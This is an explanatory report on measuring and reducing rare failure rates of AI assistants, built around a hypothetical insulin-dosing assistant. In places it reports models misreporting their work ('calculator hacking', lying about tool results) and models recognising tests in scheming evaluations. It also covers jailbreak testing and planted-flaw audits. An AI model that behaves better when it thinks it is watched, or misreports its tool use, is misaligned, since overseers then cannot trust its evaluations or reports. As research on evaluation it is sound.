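A list of failures is more useful once the company knows what they have in common. Suppose it tests 1,000 conversations and counts any dose outside the range that specialists accept as an error. Among the users are 40 who take steroids, which raise blood sugar:

| Users | Conversations | Acceptable doses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking steroids | 40 | 28 | 70% |
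| Everyone else | 960 | 922 | 96% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The assistant gets 70% of doses right for people on steroids, which the overall figure of 95% doesn't show. The 70% is uncertain because it comes from only 40 conversations. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 83%, so the company would need more conversations with such users to measure the assistant's error rate well for this group.

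In a *prespecified subgroup analysis*, the company chooses the groups before seeing any results and makes sure each has enough test cases. Medical knowledge can suggest which groups to choose. Kishore and Navaneethan expect more errors in unusual conditions such as declining kidney function, surgery, and high blood sugar caused by steroids.

Because nobody can think of every group in advance, *slice discovery* uses an algorithm to look for groups of cases with unusually many errors. It typically represents each case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers, and then searches for clusters in which the system often fails. A person or another model then tries to describe what the cases in a cluster share. In *Domino* (2022), Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tested their method on 1,235 weak groups they already knew about. It found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more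 than earlier methods. For systems that act over time, the thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* presents a technique for describing failures as logical statements about the disturbances that precede them. Such a statement might be "the other car signals a turn and then speeds up".

The more groups the company examines, the more false findings it will get. Suppose it compares 20 groups with everyone else, and the assistant actually works equally well for all of them. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one is:

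1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The company can reduce the chance of at least one false positive across the 20 comparisons to about 5% by dividing the threshold for each comparison by 20, but it will then miss more real differences, especially in small groups. Slice discovery makes false positives more likely because the algorithm may consider thousands of possible groups and report those that look worst. The company should treat its results as suggestions and test them on new conversations. If the assistant appears to fail with users over 70 who write late at night, the company can simulate 500 more such users and count the errors again.

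Even a real pattern may suggest the wrong cause. Perhaps the errors occur because these older users don't mention their kidney disease, and neither age nor the hour matters. To find out, the company can change one fact at a time and keep the rest of the conversation the same. Healey and colleagues did this when they added phrases about insulin and meals to their questions. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from the added phrase.

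### Why a count of failures is not a rate

A good search produces failures far more often than real use does. In the five-car simulation, Corso and colleagues' guided search caused collisions in 22% of runs. When disturbances occurred at their assumed everyday frequencies, the same car crashed in 0.11% of runs. The search of two-aircraft encounters with ACAS X found near-collisions in 18% of them. Lee and colleagues also cite a simulation of almost 6 million encounters in which a later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in about 0.017%. If a red team finds 50 dangerous doses, the insulin company has 50 problems to investigate but still doesn't know whether the assistant meets its limit of 1 in 10,000.

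A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. When the agent found no near-collision in an encounter, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the agent had missed it. The company can find out how much an empty search is worth by planting flaws in a copy of the assistant and counting how many the search finds. Suppose that, before the search, it thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant has a serious hidden flaw. If the search never raises false alarms, an empty result lowers that chance as follows:

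| Share of flaws the search finds | Chance of a flaw after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 13% | 47% |
| 42% | 37% |
| 95% | 5% |

The first two rows use the success rates of Anthropic's auditing agents. Even a 95% success rate on planted flaws may be too optimistic, because the people who plant them tend to choose flaws they already know how to look for.

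## Predicting how often failures will occur after release

A failure with a probability of 1 in a million happens about once a day in a product that people use a million times a day. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, the same failure would happen about 2,500 times a day. In the insulin assistant, which has 100,000 conversations a day, it would happen about once every ten days.

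An ordinary test would need about 3 million conversations without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in a million, so several methods estimate the rate from a smaller test.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes failures more frequent in the test, then gives each one less weight so that the estimated rate is right on average. Let p(x) be the probability of a conversation x in real use, and let f(x) be 1 if the assistant recommends a dangerous dose in it and 0 if not. The failure rate is the sum over all possible conversations:

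rate = Σ p(x) × f(x)

Suppose the company draws its test conversations from a different distribution, q, which contains more of the risky ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

rate = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

This is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x) over conversations drawn from q, so the company can estimate it from n test conversations:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × f(xᵢ)

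The ratio p(x) / q(x) is the conversation's *weight*. If the test makes a situation 25 times as common as it really is, each failure in that situation counts as 1/25 of a failure.

For example, suppose that in 2% of real conversations the user has already injected for the meal. The company simulates 10,000 conversations and makes this true in half of them, so each of those has a weight of 2% / 50% = 0.04. The assistant recommends 20 dangerous doses to these users and none to the others. The estimated rate is:

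20 × 0.04 / 10,000 = 0.8 in 10,000

At real frequencies, the company would have needed about 250,000 conversations to see 20 failures.

Aviation engineers use the same calculation. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often a neural network would fail to detect a runway. It fits a simple statistical model to a small number of simulated approaches, uses the model to predict which angles and distances would cause failures, and weights those failures by how likely each approach is in operation. The method was being used to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of machine-learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

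### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

The estimate of 0.8 in 10,000 relies heavily on the half of the test that had no failures. That half covers users who haven't injected, who account for 98% of real conversations. By the rule of three, its 5,000 conversations only rule out a failure rate above about 6 in 10,000 for these users.

Suppose 1% of real conversations are with users who take steroids, and the assistant recommends a dangerous dose in 1 of 100 of these. That adds 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate, which is really 1.8 in 10,000. The people who wrote the simulated users hardly thought of steroids, so such users appear in only 1 of 10,000 test conversations. Their weight is 1% / 0.01% = 100. A test of 10,000 conversations then has two likely outcomes:

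| Result among simulated users on steroids | Chance | Estimated overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous dose | about 99% | 0.8 in 10,000 |
| One dangerous dose | about 1% | 100.8 in 10,000 |

The average estimate over many such tests is correct, at 1.8 in 10,000. But the company runs only one test, and the estimate from it will almost certainly be below the company's limit and less than half the true rate. If the sampler never includes steroid users, even the average is wrong, and sampling more conversations won't help.

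Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance = (μ² / n) × [(1 − r) / r + D / r]

Here μ is the true rate and r is the share of test conversations that fail. D measures how much the mix of failures in the test differs from the mix in real use, and is 0 if the two mixes are the same. If forgotten injections were the only cause of failure, D would be 0 and the typical error would be about 22% of the true rate. When the steroid users are included, D is about 617 and the typical error is more than five times the true rate.

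The company would get no warning of this from its results. All 20 failures it saw have the same small weight, so the estimate looks very stable. Yang and colleagues point out that a tester can't tell from the weights whether the test covers failures it never produced.

One precaution is to draw half the test conversations at their real frequencies. No weight can then exceed 2, and the estimate is at least as precise as one from an ordinary test of half the size. But this still requires knowing the real frequencies, and 10,000 conversations would include only about 50 steroid users, too few to reveal the problem reliably.

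### Rare answers to the same question

A language model can also give a harmful answer to a question it usually handles safely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The requests used no tricks to get around the models' refusals. The researchers first took one "greedy" answer, the kind a model gives at temperature 0. They then took 10,000 answers in which the model picked each token at random according to its probability. A judge model decided which answers were harmful.

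| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts requests, so it doesn't mean that 74% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were harmful. Many of these requests would produce a harmful answer only once in thousands of attempts. Some of the increase could also come from the judge's false alarms, which add up over 10,000 answers.

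Sampling 10,000 answers to every request requires a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from a modified model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Both probabilities can be calculated exactly from the two models, whereas the insulin company has to guess how often its users forget an injection. The method matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

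The method also worked on harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or make something up. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when such answers were rare. These tests used only 20 questions for each behaviour.

The researchers also had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is far too small to confirm with 10,000 answers, but the researchers checked that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner under ordinary sampling. The insulin company would therefore need estimates for many wordings of a question, weighted by how often users choose them, since it would learn little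 from an exact failure probability for one wording.

The company would also need access to the model's parameters, which it won't have if it rents the model from another developer. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. They suggested extending the method to longer conversations with a simulated user, but didn't try it.

Yang and colleagues also used a modified model as the sampler, and tested it on much rarer events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For chosen tokens that appear with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computing needed to build the sampler. With 128 answers per estimate from the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the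 truth. That is accurate enough to distinguish 1 in a billion from 1 in a million, but not to determine whether an assistant with an estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. These were also artificial events in small models, and an estimate for a real failure, such as a dangerous insulin dose, could not be checked in the same way because nobody knows its true probability.

### Moving samples towards promising answers

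Liu and colleagues estimate the rate of rare failures without modifying the model. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, has the model write many answers at once. The method pauses the writing at intervals, groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in a failure, and continues more of those in the higher-likelihood groups.

Suppose the insulin assistant has 100 half-written answers, each with a weight of 1%. In 98 of them it has asked about recent injections, and in 2 it has started to calculate a dose without asking. The method continues 50 copies from each group. Each group keeps its total weight, so each copy has a weight of 98% / 50 = 1.96% in the first group and 2% / 50 = 0.04% in the second. If 5 copies from the second group end in a dangerous dose and none from the first do, the estimated probability of a dangerous dose is 5 × 0.04% = 0.2%.

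Because each group keeps its total weight, bad grouping makes the estimate less precise but leaves it right on average. In one experiment, a small story-writing model gave its story a toxic ending about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version of Weighted Ensemble grouped the unfinished stories first by the model's internal activity and later by a toxicity score, and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone required about 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling, because a story's ending is hard to predict from its start. Even with the best version, estimates from single runs varied by more than the probability being estimated.

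Liu and colleagues also compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues, giving both the same number of samples. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, Weighted Ensemble's average estimates differed from the brute-force figure by 14% to 26%, and those from the modified model differed by 31% to 129%. The comparison covered only five runs of each method.

The difference was larger when the researchers widened the definition of a failure after sampling and reused the samples. On another story prompt, the error of the modified-model method grew from 3% to 58%, while the versions of Weighted Ensemble had errors between 1% and 14%. A sampler built to produce one kind of failure may produce too few of the kinds added later. This could matter to the insulin company if specialists decided after the test that smaller overdoses are dangerous too.

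Other methods break a rare failure into more likely stages. If 1 in 10 conversations leads to a slight overdose, 1 in 10 of those to a larger one, and so on, six stages give a probability of 1 in a million. The tester starts each stage with slight variations of the cases that completed the previous one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to models whose internals the tester can't see, so it would suit a company that rents its model. The method also provides example prompts and answers at each level of severity.

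In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a very small story-writing model produces text that is hard to read. Their method repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer and tends to keep changes that make the answer more unusual. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found no examples of any event rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

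All these methods can return an estimate of zero if they never reach the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a scoring rule that can handle such estimates and penalises underestimates more than overestimates. In tests on very small models, a method that works through stages usually scored best when both kinds of error counted about equally, but an older method could score best when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. The insulin company should prefer scoring that penalises underestimates much more, because an underestimate could lead to a user's death, while an overestimate leads to extra testing.

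### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

A test of 1,000 questions is unlikely to include the most dangerous question that a million users will ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how dangerous that question will be from the riskiest ones in the test. They first estimate each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, to forecast how the highest probability grows with the number of questions:

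−ln(−ln p) = c + d × ln n

Here p is the highest elicitation probability to expect among n questions. The constants c and d come from fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest questions in the test. If p is written as a power of ten, the formula means that the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. With invented figures in which the exponent goes from −6 to −4, the next values are −2.67 and −1.78:

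| Number of questions | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with automatically generated questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions instead of a line to the riskiest ten.

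Most of these forecasts were of the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer would have required repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues did estimate this broader probability. They used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close.

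The method assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions after release, so it can't account for people who change their questions until they get a harmful answer. Because the line depends on only ten questions, a different sample can give a different forecast. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, so a forecast from 1,000 questions to a billion would go far beyond their evidence.

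Such a forecast would help the insulin company judge whether any user is likely to phrase a question in a way that makes the system answer with a dangerous dose almost every time. This is a different question from whether failures stay within the company's limit of 1 in 10,000 conversations.

### Replaying real conversations

All these methods need questions that resemble those of real users. A developer that already has a product on the market can use its users' own questions. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays the openings of real conversations through a model that it hasn't released yet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

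1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, without identifying information. It cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions counts each known kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
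5. After release, the same grader counts the misbehaviour in real conversations, and the developer compares the result with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data.

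They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were for extremist content, where the prompts had produced no unsafe answers from either model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

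The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumes that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Four categories show how mixed the results were:

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
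| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rates are per 100,000 replies. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became more common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

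Williams and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall gain partly to the many rates that hardly changed between the two models. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay itself. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and has since corrected this.

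OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts and says the method can forecast rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. The insulin company's limit of 1 in 10,000 is well above that. But an assistant with a forecast of 0.8 in 10,000 could easily exceed the limit, because its real rate would be 1.2 in 10,000 if the forecast were too low by a factor of 1.5. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is another use of importance sampling.

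### What "outcome-blinded" meant

Williams and colleagues call their GPT-5.4 forecasts "outcome-blinded", meaning that they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the real rates on April 21. The forecasts for earlier releases were entirely retrospective.

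They also corrected two mistakes after seeing the results. One had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. The other was a typing error in a GPT-5.2 rate, which had favoured the simulation in the comparison with unchanged rates. With both corrected, the simulation still beat the difficult prompts at estimating rates, but the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers say this result should no longer count as confirming their hypothesis. The forecasts and the real rates came from the same grader, so their agreement doesn't show that the grader was right.

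### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and the developer would then underestimate its failure rate. To see how easy tests are to recognise, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

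A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The reasoning explicitly mentioned the possibility of being tested in 26.8% of tests designed to provoke scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It mentioned how somebody might be checking or grading the work in 62% of the scheming tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

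Replayed conversations contain few signs of a test because real people wrote them for their own purposes. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations, and a search of its reasoning found thoughts about being tested or checked about as rarely as in real use. This is good evidence that replays look real to GPT-5.2, but a more capable model might notice differences that it missed. The search also could not detect thoughts that GPT-5.2 didn't write down.

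The assistant might recognize the insulin company's simulated users if they always state their weight, reading and meal in perfect order. To check, the company could show a separate model transcripts from its test and from a pilot and ask which are real. If that model can tell, the assistant may be able to as well.

### Why tool use is hard to replay

Many models can now search the web, edit files and run programs. Their next step depends on what these tools return, and the original result may no longer be available, for example because a web page has changed since the conversation or somebody has deleted a file. If the developer instead connects the unreleased model to live systems, the model could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

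OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used a coding agent. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to some online services. Another model then saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of this material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

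This shows that the simulated sessions looked real, but a believable result can still be wrong. If the insulin assistant could read a connected insulin pen, a simulated pen might return a record of a typical dinner injection for a user who had skipped theirs. The next dose the assistant recommends could then be too low, and no specialist reading the transcript would notice.

### Public conversations as a substitute

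Outside evaluators generally can't see a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three models. The resulting forecasts of how often the models would misbehave were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

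*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. The replays also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, although the conversations are older than the behaviour. When the grader could not see the model's reasoning, as is usual for outside evaluators, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

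For six categories related to tool use, such as lying about tool results, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little tool use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Public conversations would not help the insulin company much. Even if 1 in 1,000 WildChat conversations asked about an insulin dose, the collection would contain only about 1,000 such conversations, far fewer than the 29,956 the company needs.

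### A product with no earlier users

The insulin company can't use Deployment Simulation before its first release because it has no past conversations to replay. It could collect some in a supervised pilot where a nurse approves every dose, or by running the assistant silently alongside normal care, as hospitals sometimes do with new software. It could also use messages that patients have sent to diabetes nurses, though people may write differently to a machine.

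Volunteers in a pilot will also differ from later customers. The company can reweight the volunteers' conversations, as it would old test results, but this corrects only for differences it knows about.

Once the assistant has users, the company can replay their conversations through each new version, but a replay produces only the next reply. If the old version recommended a dose straight away and the new one first asks, "Have you already injected for this meal?", the recorded conversation contains no answer. OpenAI found no meaningful benefit from simulating several exchanges in its early trials, but those were general conversations. With the insulin assistant, the safety of the next dose depends on the user's answer, so the test would need a simulated user who forgets injections about as often as real people do.

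## Lowering the error rate

Suppose the tests and forecasts suggest that the insulin assistant recommends a dangerous dose in 3 of 10,000 conversations, three times the company's limit. The company can try to lower this rate by fixing the training data, withholding doubtful answers, adding a second program that checks the doses, or changing how people use the product. Every method has a drawback, usually that it takes specialists' time or keeps some correct answers from users.

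### Repairing the training data

Some errors come from mistakes in the examples the model learned from. Suppose clinicians wrote 10,000 sample answers for training and a few typed 40 units instead of 4. Rechecking every answer at five minutes each would take about 830 hours. The company can start with the answers that differ most from the trained model's recommendations, though this will miss mistakes the model has learned to repeat. To measure the gain, the company trains the same model once on the old examples and once on the corrected ones, then compares the two versions' error rates on the same new test conversations.

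Other errors occur because the training data has too few examples of some users. In the earlier example, the 5% of users with kidney disease accounted for about half of the overall error rate of 0.975 in 10,000. If more training examples from these users halve their rate, the overall rate falls to 0.725 in 10,000. But the extra training also changes parameters that affect other users. If the rate for those others rose from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 13,000, the overall gain would disappear, so the company has to measure the error rate for each group.

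The company can also train the model on failures it has found. Suppose a red team has collected 50 conversations in which the model gave a dangerous dose, and specialists write a safe answer for each. If the retrained model now handles all 50 safely, it may have learned to ask about earlier injections or only memorised the 50 answers. To find out, the company must set aside some failures before training, and these should differ from the rest in more than wording. For example, it could train on injections that users forgot before dinner and test on ones they forgot before bed. If dangerous doses fall from 20% to 2% in the dinner conversations but only from 20% to 18% in the bedtime ones, the training has hardly generalised.

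OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI trained the model on attacks written by other models, then tested it on prompts, half of which came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. Astra refused most of them. It also did better than its predecessors against separate attackers that adapted their messages over several turns. This is better evidence than a retest on known attacks, but Astra and its predecessors also differed in other ways, so the improvement can't all be credited to this training. OpenAI later added to its discussion of alignment tests that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

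### Why models guess

Better data cannot remove every error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) explains why models produce *hallucinations*, plausible statements that are false. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has not seen often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training, even if every training example is true.

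Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions with five options. The first leaves the remaining 30 blank and scores 70. The second guesses, gets about 6 of them right and scores about 76, despite giving about 24 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. If each wrong answer lost 9 points and each right answer earned 1, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% likely to be right. The insulin company can score its own development tests this way.

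### Withholding uncertain answers

*Abstention* means that the system declines to answer and hands the case to a person or a fallback. *Coverage* is the share of cases it still answers, and *risk*, in this context, is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a system makes 80 errors in 1,000 answers, and its developers rank the answers by a confidence score. The 200 least confident answers contain 56 of the errors. If the system withholds them, 24 errors remain in 800 answers:

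| Rule | Answers given | Errors | Risk | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 0 |
| Withhold 200 at random | 800 | about 64 | 8% | about 184 |
| Withhold the 200 least confident | 800 | 24 | 3% | 144 |
| Withhold 52 with a perfect ranking | 948 | 28 | 3% | 0 |

The second row shows that the gain comes entirely from the ranking. The last row follows from a formula that Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses to check whether a target is feasible:

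minimum share withheld = (current risk − target risk) / (1 − target risk)

Lowering the error rate from 8% to 3% by withholding outputs requires withholding at least (0.08 − 0.03) / 0.97, or about 5.2%, of them. An imperfect ranking requires withholding more.

The insulin company could get the same benefit, but it would need a large staff of nurses. If the fifth of its conversations with the lowest confidence scores contained 70% of the dangerous doses, withholding the answers in those conversations would lower the rate from 3 to 0.9 in 10,000 conversations. Nurses would then have to handle 20,000 conversations a day. At five minutes each, that would take more than 200 nurses working eight-hour shifts. They would also have to reply quickly, since a user with very high blood sugar who gets no answer may take no insulin.

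A confidence score can come from the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, or from how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The score is *calibrated* if, among answers with a score of 90%, 90% are right. Deciding which answers to withhold only requires scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. A system that scored every right answer 99% and every wrong one 98% would rank them perfectly but be badly calibrated. Calibration matters when the company wants to read the expected error rate directly from the scores. In Kotte's tests of six open models on eight datasets, average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while the average error ranged from 3% to 80%. The models tended to be most overconfident on the tasks where they made the most errors.

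### Fewer false statements or fewer answers

Abstention complicates comparisons between models. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models about people, places and other subjects. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of them correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama's rate was lower because it declined to answer more often. Some models declined so often that they were of limited use. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, gave no answer to 56% of the questions.

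Explicit instructions to abstain can have a similar drawback. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), two models told to decline when the evidence was missing gave no hallucinated answers, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. With only 50 questions, even a result with no hallucinations would be compatible with a true hallucination rate of about 6%, by the rule of three.

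Developers can also train a model to abstain from answering some questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that this reduces hallucination, but that the trained models tend to end up answering rarely and that prompts do little to change this. The paper recommends comparing models at the same answer rate, because otherwise the model that answers least often can appear the most reliable.

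Commercial models are improving, although the published figures can be hard to interpret. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company had changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told her that OpenAI had published barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. All four figures are far above the insulin company's limit, but they come from OpenAI's own test questions, which may be harder than everyday use.

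### Guarantees and what they assume

A company that picks a confidence threshold because it worked well on past cases may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a way to choose the threshold with a guarantee. The developer sets a target risk and a small permitted chance of missing it, then collects labelled cases and follows these steps:

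1. Sort the cases by confidence.
2. Choose a threshold and count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Use the exact binomial method to calculate how high the true risk could be.
4. If the result is below the target, try a lower threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.

The method divides the permitted chance that its guarantee fails by the number of thresholds it tries, as in comparisons of many subgroups. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to a network that misclassified about 6.5% of small photographs. With a target error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, the network answered 78.6% of new test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong.

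The insulin company's target is a hundred times stricter. If it tried 16 thresholds and allowed a 5% total chance of error, it would need about 57,700 answered conversations without a dangerous dose. It would need fewer if it chose the threshold on one small set of conversations and tested only that threshold on 29,956 new ones.

*Conformal risk control* gives a different guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a setting that makes a system more cautious as it rises, and a loss that never increases when it does. For the insulin assistant, the setting could be the confidence threshold. The loss for a conversation would be 1 if the assistant gives a dangerous dose and 0 if it gives a safe one or abstains. With n labelled conversations, of which k would still produce a dangerous dose, the company chooses the lowest threshold for which:

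(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

For a target of 1 in 10,000, the company needs at least 9,999 conversations and a threshold at which none of them produces a dangerous dose. This is about a third of the 29,956 conversations the ordinary test needs, because the guarantee is weaker. The chance of a dangerous dose in the next conversation is at most 1 in 10,000 when averaged over all the sets of conversations the company might have drawn, so the set it did draw may still have led to a threshold that is too low.

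Angelopoulos and colleagues show this variation in software that outlines polyps (growths in the gut) on medical images. They calibrated it on 1,000 images to miss at most 10% of a polyp's area on average, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate across all the splits was 9.87%, but results typically varied by 1.1 percentage points, so many splits had rates above 10%.

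This version of the method only controls a loss that can't rise when the assistant withholds more answers. The share of all conversations that end in a dangerous dose meets that condition, but the error rate among the answers the assistant still gives does not, because it can rise if the withheld answers were good.

Both methods assume that future cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. If the company calibrates on clinic volunteers and then sells the assistant to people with more complicated conditions, the guarantee no longer applies. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another on which the model's error rate before abstention was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 tests. A monitor given the correct answer to every case certified none of the 16. The insulin company couldn't rely on such a monitor after release, because it won't have a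 specialist's answer to every conversation.

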